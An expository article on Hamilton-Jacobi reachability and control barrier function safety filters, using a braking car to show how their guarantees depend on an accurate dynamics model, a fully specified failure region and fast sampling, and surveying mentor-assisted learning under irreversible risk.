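# Why Reachability and Barrier Safety Methods Need Accurate Models and Defined Failure Regions

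## How reachability and barrier methods keep a system out of failure

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis and control barrier functions are two methods from control theory for keeping a system, such as a car, a drone or a robot arm, out of conditions that its designer counts as failures. Engineers use them to build safety filters, which check each proposed action before it reaches the motors and adjust or replace it if it would make a later failure unavoidable. The proposed actions can come from a human driver, a hand-designed controller or a neural network.

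### States, actions and the point of no return

The *state* of a system is a list of quantities that is enough to predict what the system does next. For a car driving straight at a wall, the state is the distance to the wall and the speed. An *action* is whatever the controller can set at each moment, here the brake or the throttle. Actions have physical limits, since brakes can deliver only so much force. The *dynamics model* is the rule that gives the next state from the current state and action. If s is the state, a is the action and f is the model, the next state is f(s, a).

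The *failure region* (most papers say "failure set") contains the states in which the system has already failed. For the car, these are the states with no distance left.

A car one metre from the wall at motorway speed is not in the failure region, because it hasn't touched anything, but it will hit the wall whatever the driver does. The *unsafe set* contains every state from which no sequence of actions avoids failure, including the failure region itself. The remaining states form the largest possible *safe set*, from which at least one way of acting avoids failure for ever, according to the model. On a chart with distance along one axis and speed along the other, the car's failure region is a line at zero distance. The unsafe set extends out from that line, and reaches further at higher speeds.

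Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, call this the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. Their example is an autonomous car approaching stopped traffic at speed. Accelerating causes no immediate collision, but it can make a collision moments later unavoidable, while braking now would stop the car in time. A rule that forbade only actions with immediately bad results would allow the car to accelerate.

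A system can pass the point of no return even when it is at rest and within its limits. *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, a tutorial on this family of methods by Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, uses the example of a pendulum that a motor at its base must keep upright. The pendulum weighs 2 kg and is 1 m long, the motor can apply at most 3 newton-metres of torque, and the pendulum may not tilt by more than 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees) or rotate faster than 0.6 radians per second. At a tilt of 0.2 radians, gravity already exerts a torque of about 4 newton-metres, so a pendulum at rest there will fall past the tilt limit even with the motor at full torque. From rest, the motor can stop it from falling only at tilts up to about 0.15 radians, half the permitted tilt.

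### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Reachability analysis computes the unsafe set from the failure region and the dynamics model. The designer first replaces the yes-or-no question of whether the system fails with a number, using a *margin function* ℓ(s) that is negative inside the failure region and positive outside it. A common choice is the distance to the region's boundary, with a minus sign inside the region.

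The *value function* V(s) is then the smallest margin the system will meet from state s onwards if it acts as safely as it can. A negative value means that even the best attempt passes through the failure region. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, write the equation for it as

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }.

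The term f(s, a) is the state that the model predicts after action a, and V(f(s, a)) is the closest approach to failure from that state on. The maximum selects the action that keeps this closest approach as far from failure as possible. The minimum then takes the smaller of this value and the current margin, because the closest approach happens either now or later. Control theorists call the full equation the safety Bellman equation, after Richard Bellman, whose dynamic programming breaks a long decision problem into single steps by relating the value of each state to the value of the next.

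V appears on both sides of the equation, so a computer solves it by applying the right-hand side repeatedly. It starts with V equal to ℓ, which is negative only in the failure region. The first application also makes V negative at states from which every action leads into the failure region at the next step. The second adds states that are two steps from an unavoidable failure. The negative area grows backwards from the failure region until it stops changing. The final area is the unsafe set, which the technical literature calls the *backward reachable tube*. The word "tube" means that failure may come at any time within the period considered, while *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses "backward reachable set" only for failure at exactly the end of that period. The minimum in the equation keeps V from exceeding ℓ, so the unsafe set always contains the failure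 region.

The finished value function also supplies a controller. At each state, the safest action is the one that maximises V(f(s, a)).

The price is computation. The standard method stores V on a grid that covers the state space, and with 100 grid points per variable a system with three state variables needs a million points, one with six a trillion. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, put the practical limit at about six continuous variables. For larger systems, Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, connected the equation to reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its decisions by trial and error. A neural network then approximates V, and the training usually relies on a discounted version of the equation:

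V(s) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) },

where γ is a number slightly below 1. As Nakamura and colleagues explain, discounting makes the repeated updates settle on a single solution. The original equation has others: a constant lower than every margin satisfies it too, and would label every state unsafe. Both versions remain in current use. *Safety with Agency* (2025), on a filter for human racing drivers, scores the state and the action together, which lets the filter rate a proposed action directly. *When World Models Lie* (2026) applies the equation to states that a learned model computes from observations such as images.

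### Barrier functions

A barrier function avoids the search for the whole unsafe set. The designer chooses a function h(s) that is positive inside some safe set and zero on its edge, and then restricts the actions so that the state never crosses the edge. The chosen set can be much smaller than the largest safe set. The restriction is a condition on how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −α h.

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes as the system moves, and α is a positive constant. Deep inside the set, h is large and may fall quickly. Near the edge the permitted rate of fall shrinks, and on the edge h may not fall at all. Wabersich and colleagues compare the effect to braking. A large α lets the system move towards the edge and slow down late, while a small one makes it slow down early. Outside the set h is negative and the condition requires it to rise, so a system pushed over the edge by noise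 or a modelling error heads back. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) stress in *Control Barrier Functions* that this property matters in practice. The general theory replaces the constant with any strictly increasing function of h that is zero where h is zero.

The function h is a *control barrier function* only if, at every state it has to cover, at least one available action satisfies the condition. The car's distance to the wall does not meet this requirement on its own, because it shrinks at the car's current speed, which braking cannot change instantly. The designer needs a function that combines distance with speed, such as the distance that would remain after a full stop.

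For many machines the motion splits into a part that happens without any control and a part proportional to the action, ds/dt = f₀(s) + g(s)a. The rate of change of h is then ∇h(s)·(f₀(s) + g(s)a), where the gradient ∇h lists how strongly h responds to each state variable. This expression is a straight-line function of the action, so the condition cuts the space of actions along a flat boundary, with the permitted actions on one side. Let a₀ be the action that the driver or the main controller proposes. The filter solves a small optimisation problem:

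minimise ½‖a − a₀‖² over a, subject to ∇h(s)·(f₀(s) + g(s)a) ≥ −α h(s).

If a₀ satisfies the condition, the solution is a₀ itself. Otherwise, the solution is the permitted action closest to a₀. Problems of this form, called quadratic programs, can be solved quickly enough to run at every control cycle. Ames and colleagues note that when the action has no limits, a formula gives the solution directly.

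Finding a valid barrier function h is much harder than using one. Hsu and colleagues call this an open research problem for complex systems. They also note that wherever the reachability value function V is differentiable, V is itself a barrier function, and its safe set is the largest one. Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig (2026) build on this link between the two methods in *CN-CBF*. They compute V for a robot and a single moving obstacle, train a neural network to approximate it, and combine one copy of the network per obstacle into a barrier function for a ground robot or a quadrotor moving among pedestrians.

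### Two forms of safety filter

Hsu and colleagues divide every safety filter's work into monitoring, which checks whether a proposed action is acceptable, and intervention, which changes the action if it is not. Intervention usually takes one of two forms.

A switching filter either passes the proposed action through or hands control to a backup controller. If the filter has a value function, it allows the proposed action when V(f(s, a₀)) is zero or more and otherwise substitutes the safest action. Such a filter overrides only actions that would leave the largest safe set, so no correct filter can interfere less. A designer who has no value function can write a simple backup controller instead, such as one that brakes to a standstill. Before each action, the filter simulates that action followed by a fixed number of steps of the backup. It accepts the action only if the simulated path avoids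 failure and ends somewhere the backup can remain indefinitely, such as at rest. Every accepted action therefore leaves a tested path to safety, though the filter may never need to use it. This filter is more cautious than one with a value function because it rejects actions after which only a better backup could avoid failure. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) uses a filter with this kind of backup controller.

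The minimal-correction filter solves the barrier optimisation above, changing the proposed action only as much as the condition requires. It starts to act before the system reaches the edge of the safe set, so its interventions tend to be smoother.

Wabersich and colleagues tested both forms on the simulated pendulum, using an exact model. To try to break the limits, they had the main controller command full torque for six seconds, reversing direction every two seconds. Every filter kept the pendulum within the limits. The filter that switched to a simple backup controller protected only a small set of states and switched rapidly between the two commands, which engineers call chattering. A switching filter based on reachability, whose value function took about a minute to compute on a laptop, had a much larger safe set and intervened less, but some chattering remained. The barrier filter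 removed the chattering, but its safe set was notably smaller than the reachability filter's.

### Origins

All of these methods rely on *set invariance*. A set of states is invariant if a system that starts inside it never leaves. In 1942 Nagumo proved that a set with a smooth edge is invariant exactly when the system's motion never points outwards at the edge, or, in the notation above, when dh/dt ≥ 0 wherever h = 0. Ames and colleagues recount that other mathematicians rediscovered the result several times, including Bony and Brezis around 1970. Viability theory later extended it to systems whose controller can choose among actions.

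Reachability analysis also draws on game theory. In the 1950s Rufus Isaacs, a colleague of Bellman at the RAND Corporation, studied contests between a pursuer and an evader. He showed that one can determine whether the pursuer wins by solving a game about how close the pursuer gets. The value function in reachability similarly determines whether a system can fail from how close it gets to failure. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005) gave the approach its modern form in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*. In their game, the controller steers away from the failure region, and an opponent representing disturbances or another vehicle steers towards it. They proved that the solution of a particular partial differential equation defines the unsafe set, and they released software to compute it.

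In their example, two aircraft count as having failed once they are within five miles of each other. The unsafe set extends many miles ahead of an aircraft but hardly at all behind it, because aircraft only fly forwards. In the discrete equation, the opponent chooses a disturbance d, so V(f(s, a)) becomes the minimum of V(f(s, a, d)) over every d that the designer allows for.

Barrier methods developed alongside reachability methods. Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004), in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, wanted to prove a system safe without computing which states it can reach. Their *barrier certificate* is a function B that is positive throughout the failure region (their term is "unsafe region"), zero or negative at every starting state, and never increasing along the system's path where B equals zero. A path that starts where B is zero or negative therefore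 can't enter the failure region. Setting B equal to −h turns the requirement that B not increase at zero into Nagumo's condition.

This kind of certificate checks a system whose controller is already fixed. Wieland and colleagues defined the first control barrier functions by adding the choice of action. Their condition in effect never let h fall, so the system could not move closer to the edge of the safe set, even from deep inside it. Ames and colleagues relaxed the condition to the braking form and combined it with the quadratic program. An early application, in 2014, was adaptive cruise control. Engineers have since used barrier functions on walking robots, trucks, racing drones and, in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), an F-16 test jet.

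### What the designer supplies

Both methods require the designer to supply a dynamics model and a failure region. The model enters the reachability equation as f and the barrier condition through dh/dt. Wabersich and colleagues count deriving and checking such models among the most time-consuming parts of designing a safety-critical controller. The failure region determines the sign of ℓ at every state and where h must not be positive. In the standard account that Nakamura and colleagues give, a domain expert writes down this region before any computation begins.

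## Theory: where the proofs use the model and the failure region

Reachability analysis and barrier functions each come with a proof that the system never fails. Every step of these short proofs relies on an assumption the designer has made about the real machine. The example of a car braking for a wall shows what each assumption contributes and what happens when it is false.

### The braking car

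The car drives straight at a wall at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and its brakes can take 8 m/s off its speed every second. Its state is again the distance to the wall, here called the gap d, and the speed v. The gap serves as the margin ℓ. A car that brakes at a constant rate b needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. Nothing is safer here than full braking at once, so the value function is

V(d, v) = d − v²/(2 × 8).

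At 20 m/s the last term is 25 m. A switching filter lets the driver hold that speed until the gap has shrunk to 25 m and then brakes fully, and the car stops exactly at the wall. A real designer would add a margin. Without one, any dangerous error ends in a collision, at a speed given by

(impact speed)² = v² − 2bd,

where b is the deceleration that the road really allows and d is the real gap when the brakes take hold.

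### The reachability argument

The proof assumes that the system starts in a state s where V(s) is zero or more. Bansal and colleagues state this condition explicitly, saying that the controller keeps the system in the safe set if it starts there. The proof does not apply if someone switches the filter on when the car is already 20 m from the wall and moving at 20 m/s.

The safety Bellman equation sets V(s) to the smaller of the present margin ℓ(s) and the best value that any action can secure at the next step. If V(s) is at least zero, then ℓ(s) is too, and the system has not failed yet. This conclusion depends on the *failure region*, because ℓ measures distance only to the failures that the designer has described as a function of the state. If the wall is 3 m nearer than the map shows, the filter starts braking when the real gap is 22 m instead of 25 m, and the car hits the wall at about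 6.9 m/s.

The best value at the next step is also at least zero, so some action leads to a state from which the car can still avoid failure. This step requires *sufficient control authority*, meaning that the maximum in the equation must range only over actions the car can carry out.

The controller now has to pick that action, and the right action depends on the state. The proof assumes that the controller *has the true state*. If the speedometer shows 18 m/s when the car is doing 20, the filter calculates a stopping distance of 20.25 m, starts braking at that distance from the wall, and the car hits the wall at about 8.7 m/s. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) states this assumption at the outset and considers only systems whose full state is observable.

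Once the controller applies the action a, the proof assumes that the next state is f(s, a), so it needs *correct dynamics*. The new state then has a value of at least zero, and the same reasoning applies to it and to every state after it. If the road is slippery and allows only 5 m/s² of braking, this reasoning fails at the first step. The filter still brakes at 25 m, and the car hits the wall at about 12.2 m/s. One can describe the fault as a wrong model or as missing control authority, since the command "full braking" is available but slows the car less than the model predicts.

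On the slippery road, the true value function is d − v²/10. The car entered the real unsafe set 40 m from the wall, and the filter let the driver's commands through for the next 15 m. By the time it intervened, the true value was −15 m. Underestimating the available braking is harmless in this example. If the road allowed braking at 10 m/s², the car could stop in 20 m, and the filter would brake 5 m earlier than necessary. Designers therefore add a bounded disturbance to the model, which makes the system more cautious.

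The loop also assumes *fast enough sampling*. The function f must describe the motion over one full filter period, and the system must not enter and leave the failure region between two checks. Bansal and colleagues work in continuous time, where this problem does not arise, but they require f to be smooth enough that the starting state and the inputs determine a single path.

### The barrier theorem

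The main theorem on control barrier functions, as Ames and colleagues present it, is about the set of states where h ≥ 0. If h is a control barrier function and the controller always chooses actions that satisfy dh/dt ≥ −αh, a system that starts in this set stays in it. The theorem also requires the chosen action to vary continuously with the state and the gradient of h to be nonzero on the boundary of the set.

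*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) proves the central claim in two lines. On the edge of the safe set, h is zero, so the condition becomes dh/dt ≥ 0, and Nagumo's theorem then implies that the system cannot leave the set. *On the Properties of Optimal-Decay Control Barrier Functions* (2025) concludes from this that the condition matters for invariance only where h equals zero. When α is a constant, the claim can also be proved directly. If h never falls faster than αh, then h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt), and the right-hand side never becomes negative.

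Without the requirement on the gradient, the edge test does not guarantee safety. Suppose h is the cube of the gap d. Its rate of change is −3d²v, which is zero at the wall whatever the car's speed v, so a car driving straight through the wall would pass the test. Ames and colleagues note that an earlier statement of the theorem left this requirement out, although the proof depended on it.

The model and the failure region enter the theorem through h. Ames and colleagues describe one way to construct h from an evading manoeuvre, such as swerving or braking hard. The designer takes a function ρ that is negative wherever the state is not allowed, simulates the manoeuvre from each state, and sets h to the lowest value of ρ along the simulated path. For the car, ρ is the gap and the manoeuvre is full braking, which gives

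h = d − v²/(2 × 8).

In this example, h equals the value function. The d comes from the failure region and the 8 from the dynamics model, so the formula depends on both before the filter makes its first decision.

If the car really slows at rate b, then h changes at the rate

dh/dt = −v + vb/8.

On the dry road, full braking makes this exactly zero, which is just enough at the edge. Suppose the car reaches the edge on the slippery road, at 20 m/s and 25 m from the wall. The filter still uses the dry-road model, in which full braking satisfies the condition, so it chooses full braking. But the car slows at only 5 m/s², and h falls at 20 − 12.5 = 7.5 m/s. The car hits the wall at 12.2 m/s, as it did with the switching filter. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that h is a control barrier function. On this road it isn't, because no available action satisfies the condition at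 the edge. With b = 5, the rate under full braking is −3v/8, so h keeps falling for as long as the car moves.

A barrier filter with a small α starts braking long before the edge of the safe set, which can hide a bad model. With α = 0.5 per second, the filter begins to slow a car travelling at 20 m/s when the gap is 65 m, and the car avoids the wall even on the slippery road. With α = 1 per second, it begins at 45 m, and the car hits the wall at roughly 6 m/s. The theorem does not distinguish between these settings. The extra distance comes from tuning, so a designer who relies on it has to check how much model error it covers.

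Tonkens and Herbert (2022), in *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, call a function with the right signs a *candidate*. It is valid only if an available action satisfies the condition everywhere in its set and that set lies within the largest safe set. Limits on the action make this hard. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) gives a simpler test for actions without limits, where the designer needs to check only the states in which the action has no influence on h. With the formula above, a car with unlimited brakes would pass this test on any road, because some braking force would always be large enough.

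Tonkens and Herbert repair invalid candidates by starting the reachability computation from the candidate instead of from ℓ. Each iteration is at least as safe as the one before it, and the final result is valid. However, the method needs known dynamics and obstacles. It would correct a wrong stopping formula for 8 m/s², but it would not correct the 8 m/s² figure if that were wrong.

An error in the failure region affects the barrier theorem differently, because the theorem's premises can all remain true. Suppose the wall stands 3 m nearer than the map shows. The filter brakes when h reaches zero, the road provides the full 8 m/s² of deceleration, and h stays at zero as predicted. The conclusion also holds, because the car never leaves the set where h is zero or more. The car still hits the wall at 6.9 m/s, because that set includes positions up to 3 m past the front of the wall. The theorem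 guarantees only that the system stays in the set h defines, so someone has to establish separately that the set contains no failures.

### Sampling and delay

The barrier theorem applies to a controller that recomputes its action at every instant. Brunke, Zhou and colleagues point out in *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* that a filter would have to solve its optimisation problem infinitely fast to preserve the guarantee. A computer solves the problem at intervals and holds the action constant in between, so the guarantee holds only at the instants when the computer solves it.

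Suppose a barrier filter with a very large α, which brakes only at the edge, checks the car five times a second. At one check, the gap is slightly over 25 m, so the filter lets the driver's command through. By the next check, 0.2 s later, the car is 4 m closer, and even with braking it hits the wall at about 8 m/s. A delay of 0.2 s between the command and the brakes has the same effect.

In *Safe Input Regulation for Robotic Systems*, Singletary (2022) simulated this kind of failure on a Segway, a two-wheeled balancing robot. The filter was meant to keep the robot within half a metre of its starting point, using position estimates from noisy sensors. With an ordinary barrier condition, the filter succeeded when it ran 40 times a second but failed at 20 times a second, and also failed with an input delay of 30 milliseconds. A stricter condition, which accounted for motion between samples and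 errors in the estimates, kept the robot within its limits.

For a delay of known length, Singletary's filter stores the commands it has already sent, uses the model to predict where the system will be when the next command takes effect, and checks the command for that future state. The car's filter would predict a position 4 m ahead and brake at 29 m, and the car would stop in time. The theorem behind this method assumes an accurate model, because the filter relies on a prediction over the length of the delay. On the slippery road, the corrected filter would still let the car hit the wall at 12.2 m/s.

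Faster sampling does not always keep a system in its safe set. Brunke and colleagues simulated a two-variable system, fitted to data from a real quadrotor, with a filter that ran a thousand times a second and a barrier function h that described an ellipse. At some states inside the ellipse, the action has no immediate effect on h, so the condition permits every action and the filter passes on the main controller's command unchanged. Near those states, the condition permits very large actions. The filter began to switch between commands as far apart as −3.2 and 2.0, although the main controller's command was a constant −0.1, and the system eventually left the safe set. One of their remedies moves the filter's commands towards those of a known safe controller as the action's effect on h approaches zero. In the simulation, it removed both the switching and the violation.

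### Failures that nobody specified

A program can detect that a model is wrong by comparing the model's predictions with measurements. After half a second of braking on the slippery road, the car is moving at 17.5 m/s, while the model predicts 16 m/s, though for this car detection would come too late.

A failure missing from the failure region leaves no such evidence. Suppose the map omits a second wall, well in front of the first. The margin ℓ measures the distance to the first wall, V is well above zero, and the filter passes every command until the car hits the second wall at 20 m/s. Until then, the speed and position match the model's predictions, so a monitor has no discrepancy to detect. A better model of the brakes would not prevent the crash.

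A failure can also involve quantities that the state leaves out. Suppose the car carries a load that topples whenever deceleration exceeds 6 m/s². When the filter brakes fully at 25 m, it prevents a collision but causes a different failure by toppling the load. The gap and the speed don't determine whether the load has fallen, so no choice of ℓ(d, v) can represent this failure. The designer would first have to add the load's position to the state and its motion to the model.

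Tonkens and Herbert describe safety as keeping the state out of "pre-defined failure regions", such as collisions and traffic violations. Ganai and colleagues likewise describe reachability analysis as a computation for a specified model and target set. Neither proof has a step that could find a failure the definition omits. Some newer methods learn the failure region from examples or instructions, so the region depends on what those examples or instructions cover.

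### Why trial and error cannot supply the knowledge

Someone has to provide all of these inputs before the system first moves. When some mistakes are permanent, the system cannot in general learn these inputs the way reinforcement learning does, by acting and observing the results.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a version with two environments and two actions, which it credits to Hutter (2005). In the first environment, the action α leads to "hell", where the reward is 0 for ever, and β leads to "heaven", where it is 1 for ever. In the second, the actions have the opposite effects. Nothing distinguishes the environments before the first action, so any learner must choose α with the same probability p in both. Compared with a learner that knows which environment it is in, it loses an expected pT of reward over T steps in the first environment and (1 − p)T in the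 second. At least one of these losses is T/2 or more. The learner finds out which environment it is in immediately after acting, but by then it can't change the outcome.

This argument holds regardless of computing power, even if the learner knows everything else about the problem. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (2016) describes a learner that knows the environment's complete structure except which action is the good one. If both possibilities are equally likely, no algorithm can bring the expected loss below T/2.

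The missing fact can concern either input to a safety filter, the dynamics model or the failure region. Two roads may look the same but differ in grip, and therefore in dynamics. Two environments may also have the same dynamics but differ in which states count as failures. Sometimes one cautious action is safe in both environments. A driver who brakes 40 m from the wall will stop on a road that allows braking at 8 m/s² and on one that allows only 5 m/s². But to know that 40 m is enough, the driver must know before the attempt that the road allows at least 5 m/s².

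*Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* (2023) defines this precisely. The learner starts with a set of candidate dynamics and a known region in which the state must remain. It may start a trial from a state only if the resulting path stays in the region under every candidate that still fits the data. Each trial can rule out candidates and so make new starting states available. For example, suppose the state is a number x that must stay between −1 and 1, and each step multiplies it by an unknown constant c. If the learner knows that c lies between −2 and 2, it can safely run one step from 0.4, which reveals c exactly. If c could be any number, the only safe start is x = 0, where the state never moves and the trial gives no information about c.

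An earlier version of this work, *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems from Short Trajectories* (2020), gives an algorithm for learning linear systems from one-step trials. The algorithm either recovers the true dynamics safely or certifies that they cannot be learned safely. Even when it succeeds, it relies on the initial set of candidate dynamics and the known region.

Most reinforcement learning theory assumes the problem does not arise. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls irreversible bad states "traps" and observes that algorithms with guarantees for broad classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random. Such guarantees suit settings where no mistake is fatal, or where many fatal mistakes during training are acceptable.

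### Asking a mentor

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) sorts the ways around the problem into three groups: assuming the learner can recover from every error, giving it enough prior knowledge to avoid disaster, and letting it ask for help. The filters described above depend on prior knowledge, which the third approach replaces with a helper who already knows what to do.

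*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) works out when this is enough. At each step, the agent sees an input, a list of n numbers describing its situation, and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows the action the mentor would take. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, which the agent never observes. The agent's chance of survival is the product of these probabilities over all T steps, and its *regret* is the mentor's chance of survival minus its own. The aim is for the regret to approach zero as T grows, while the agent asks for help in a shrinking fraction of steps.

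The agent also needs a basis for applying an answer to situations other than the one it asked about. The paper assumes *local generalization*: if the agent takes the action the mentor chose for another input, its chance of avoiding catastrophe falls by at most L times the distance between the two inputs, where L is a constant. For example, the mentor's advice about braking at 30 m is then nearly right at 31 m.

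This assumption alone is not enough. The paper's first theorem shows that any agent that asks the mentor in a shrinking fraction of steps has worst-case regret approaching 1, so the agent can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe even when the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the inputs, which are numbers between 0 and 1, into many short sections and chooses the correct one of two actions independently in each, so an answer in one section gives no information about the others. The sections are so short that each wrong action adds only a tiny risk, as local generalization requires, but the agent makes so many mistakes that the risks add up.

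For example, with a million steps, 10,000 sections, L = 1 and 1,000 questions, at least 9,000 sections receive no answer, and guessing there produces about 450,000 wrong actions. Each wrong action adds an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but the agent's chance of getting through all million steps is about 1 in 77,000.

A guarantee becomes possible if the mentor's policy for choosing actions belongs to a known family that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are harmless. The paper measures simplicity with two standard quantities from learning theory, the VC dimension and the Littlestone dimension. If only the VC dimension is finite, the inputs must also be somewhat random instead of chosen freely by an adversary. The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and occasionally queries the mentor at random to update the weights. It also queries the mentor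 whenever the current input is far from every earlier input for which the mentor recommended the action the algorithm is about to take. The weights limit the number of mistakes and the distance rule limits the harm from each one, so together they bring both the regret and the query rate to zero as T grows.

The 2025 follow-up extends the guarantee to agents whose actions determine which situations they face later, and which must also earn reward. The agent's average reward per step approaches that of a mentor starting from the same state, although the gap between their total rewards can keep growing. The guarantee holds without resets and without assuming that the agent can recover from its errors. The number of questions grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is how many numbers describe the situation. Leaving out constant factors, a million steps would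 require about 32,000 questions when n is 1 and over 500,000 when n is 10. Plaut and colleagues accept that the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

Their guarantee also needs exact distances between situations. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which does not exist. The distances must also reflect what matters for safety. If the description of a road leaves out whether it is wet, the distance between a wet road and a dry one can be zero, even though the mentor's advice for one can be disastrous on the other. The agent must therefore observe the whole state, as it must in the reachability proof.

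In both papers the agent starts without a dynamics model or a list of catastrophes, because the mentor's actions already take them into account. The guarantee is relative to that mentor. For example, a mentor who does not know that a load can topple will brake at 8 m/s², and an agent that learns to do the same has no regret, even if the load topples. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications therefore need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that where none exists it may be better not to build the application.

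## Theory: guarantees that allow for bounded error, and what they cost

A designer rarely knows exactly how hard a car can brake, but may know that the figure lies between 5 and 8 m/s². Both reachability and barrier methods can work with such a range. Their proofs then hold without an exact model, as long as the true value stays within the range. However, the safety filter has to plan for the worst error the range allows, even when the real error is small.

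### A game against the error

In reachability analysis, the error takes the part of the opponent in the pursuit games described earlier. Let w be any error within the bound. The equation becomes

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of min over w of V(f(s, a, w)) }.

The minimum over w is inside the maximum over a, so the error can depend on the action the controller has just chosen. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) describes the same rule in continuous time, where the disturbance can depend on the controller's actions so far but not on its future ones. This gives the disturbance a slight advantage and makes the result more cautious.

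The safety proof changes in only one place. If V(s) is zero or more, some action leads to a state with a value of at least zero for every allowed error w, because V already takes the minimum over those errors. The same argument then applies from the new state. The proof holds even if wind and road surfaces happen to produce the most harmful allowed error at every step.

For the braking car, suppose that full braking slows the car at 8 − w m/s², where w lies between 0 and 3. The most harmful error is always 3, so V is the slippery road's value function, d − v²/10, and at 20 m/s the filter starts braking 40 m from the wall. On the slippery road, the car now stops in time. On an icier road that allows only 4 m/s², the error exceeds the bound, and the car hits the wall at about 8.9 m/s.

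Engineers take such bounds from manufacturers' data sheets, physical laws or test data. Some systems learn them in flight, and others use conformal calibration, which sets a threshold from held-out data.

### What a larger bound costs

The filter designed for braking at 5 m/s² takes over at 40 m on every road, even a dry one where 25 m would be enough. Full braking on the dry road slows the car at 8 m/s², which raises V above zero, so a switching filter soon returns control to the driver. If the driver keeps trying to hold the speed, the filter brakes repeatedly, and the car slows at about 5 m/s² on average. The car then covers the last 40 m in 4 seconds, compared with 3.25 seconds under a filter designed for the dry road.

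A larger error bound also lowers the car's maximum safe speed. Suppose its sensors detect walls only from 30 m away. The car can drive at up to 21.9 m/s if its brakes are certain to deliver 8 m/s², 17.3 m/s if 5 m/s², and 7.7 m/s if only 1 m/s². Once the allowed error equals the full braking force, every state in which the car is moving towards the wall is unsafe. If the error could also push the car forwards, as a steep icy slope might, even a stationary car is unsafe, and the safe set is empty.

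The set of permitted actions also shrinks as the bound widens. Kamaldar (2026), in *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty*, notes that a wide enough bound can leave a barrier filter with no permitted action, even when a safe action physically exists.

### Barrier conditions with an allowance for error

An ordinary barrier filter that ignores error still provides a weaker guarantee, called *input-to-state safety*. The system may leave the safe set, but only by an amount that depends on the size of the error.

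Consider a robot that moves at whatever speed its controller commands, apart from a small error. Let x be its gap to a wall and a the commanded rate of change of the gap, which is negative when the robot approaches. The gap really changes at the rate a + w, where w is at most δ in either direction. With h = x, the filter permits only commands for which a ≥ −αx, so

dx/dt ≥ −αx − δ.

Now let y = x + δ/α. Since δ/α is constant, y changes at the same rate as x, and the inequality becomes dy/dt ≥ −αy. This is the ordinary barrier condition for y, so if y starts at zero or more, it stays there. Therefore

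x ≥ −δ/α.

With an error of up to 0.1 m/s, the robot can go up to 10 cm past the line if α = 1 per second, or 2 cm if α = 5 per second. At either depth, the filter commands a retreat at 0.1 m/s, which cancels the worst error. To keep the robot from hitting a wall, the designer would draw the line 10 cm or 2 cm in front of the wall, depending on α.

A larger α reduces the intrusion but requires a faster controller. If the controller holds each command for T seconds, a robot approaching at the highest permitted speed travels αTx before the next update, which takes it past the line if αT is greater than 1. With α = 5, the controller must therefore update at least five times a second, even with no error.

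A *robust* barrier condition builds the error into the filter instead. For the robot, it requires a ≥ −αx + δ, which keeps x at zero or more under every allowed error. If the actual error is zero, the robot stops 10 cm short of the line with α = 1. The designer loses the same 10 cm of space as before. For a general system with an error w of size at most δ added to its motion, the condition is

∇h(s)·(f₀(s) + g(s)a) − ‖∇h(s)‖δ ≥ −αh(s).

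The subtracted term is the most that the error can reduce the rate of change of h. It does not depend on the action, so a quadratic program can still enforce the condition.

*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) combines the two kinds of guarantee for errors in the action itself. Let q = ‖∇h·g‖ measure how strongly the action influences h, and let δ now bound the error in the action. The error can reduce the rate of change of h by at most qδ. The paper strengthens the barrier condition by adding γ₁q + γ₂q² to the rate it requires, where γ₁ and γ₂ are positive constants. If δ is no more than γ₁, the added term outweighs the error, and the system stays in the original safe set. If δ is larger, the net shortfall is (δ − γ₁)q − γ₂q², which is never more than (δ − γ₁)²/(4γ₂). The same substitution as for the robot then gives

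h ≥ −(δ − γ₁)²/(4γ₂α).

Earlier methods used only one of the two terms. With the squared term alone, the guarantee covers an enlarged set but generally not the original one. With the linear term alone, it covers the original set only up to an error of γ₁.

### When the brakes are already at their limit

The bound −δ/α depends on the robot being able to command a retreat after it crosses the safety boundary. A car already braking fully has no further action available, so the bound fails.

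In the earlier example, the car reaches the edge of its dry-road safe set on the slippery road, where h falls at 7.5 m/s although the model predicts no change. This error shrinks as the car slows, so its maximum, δ, is 7.5 m/s. With α = 5 per second, the formula −δ/α gives a lower bound of −1.5 m for h, but h would actually reach −15 m, because the car would stop 15 m past the wall's position if nothing blocked it.

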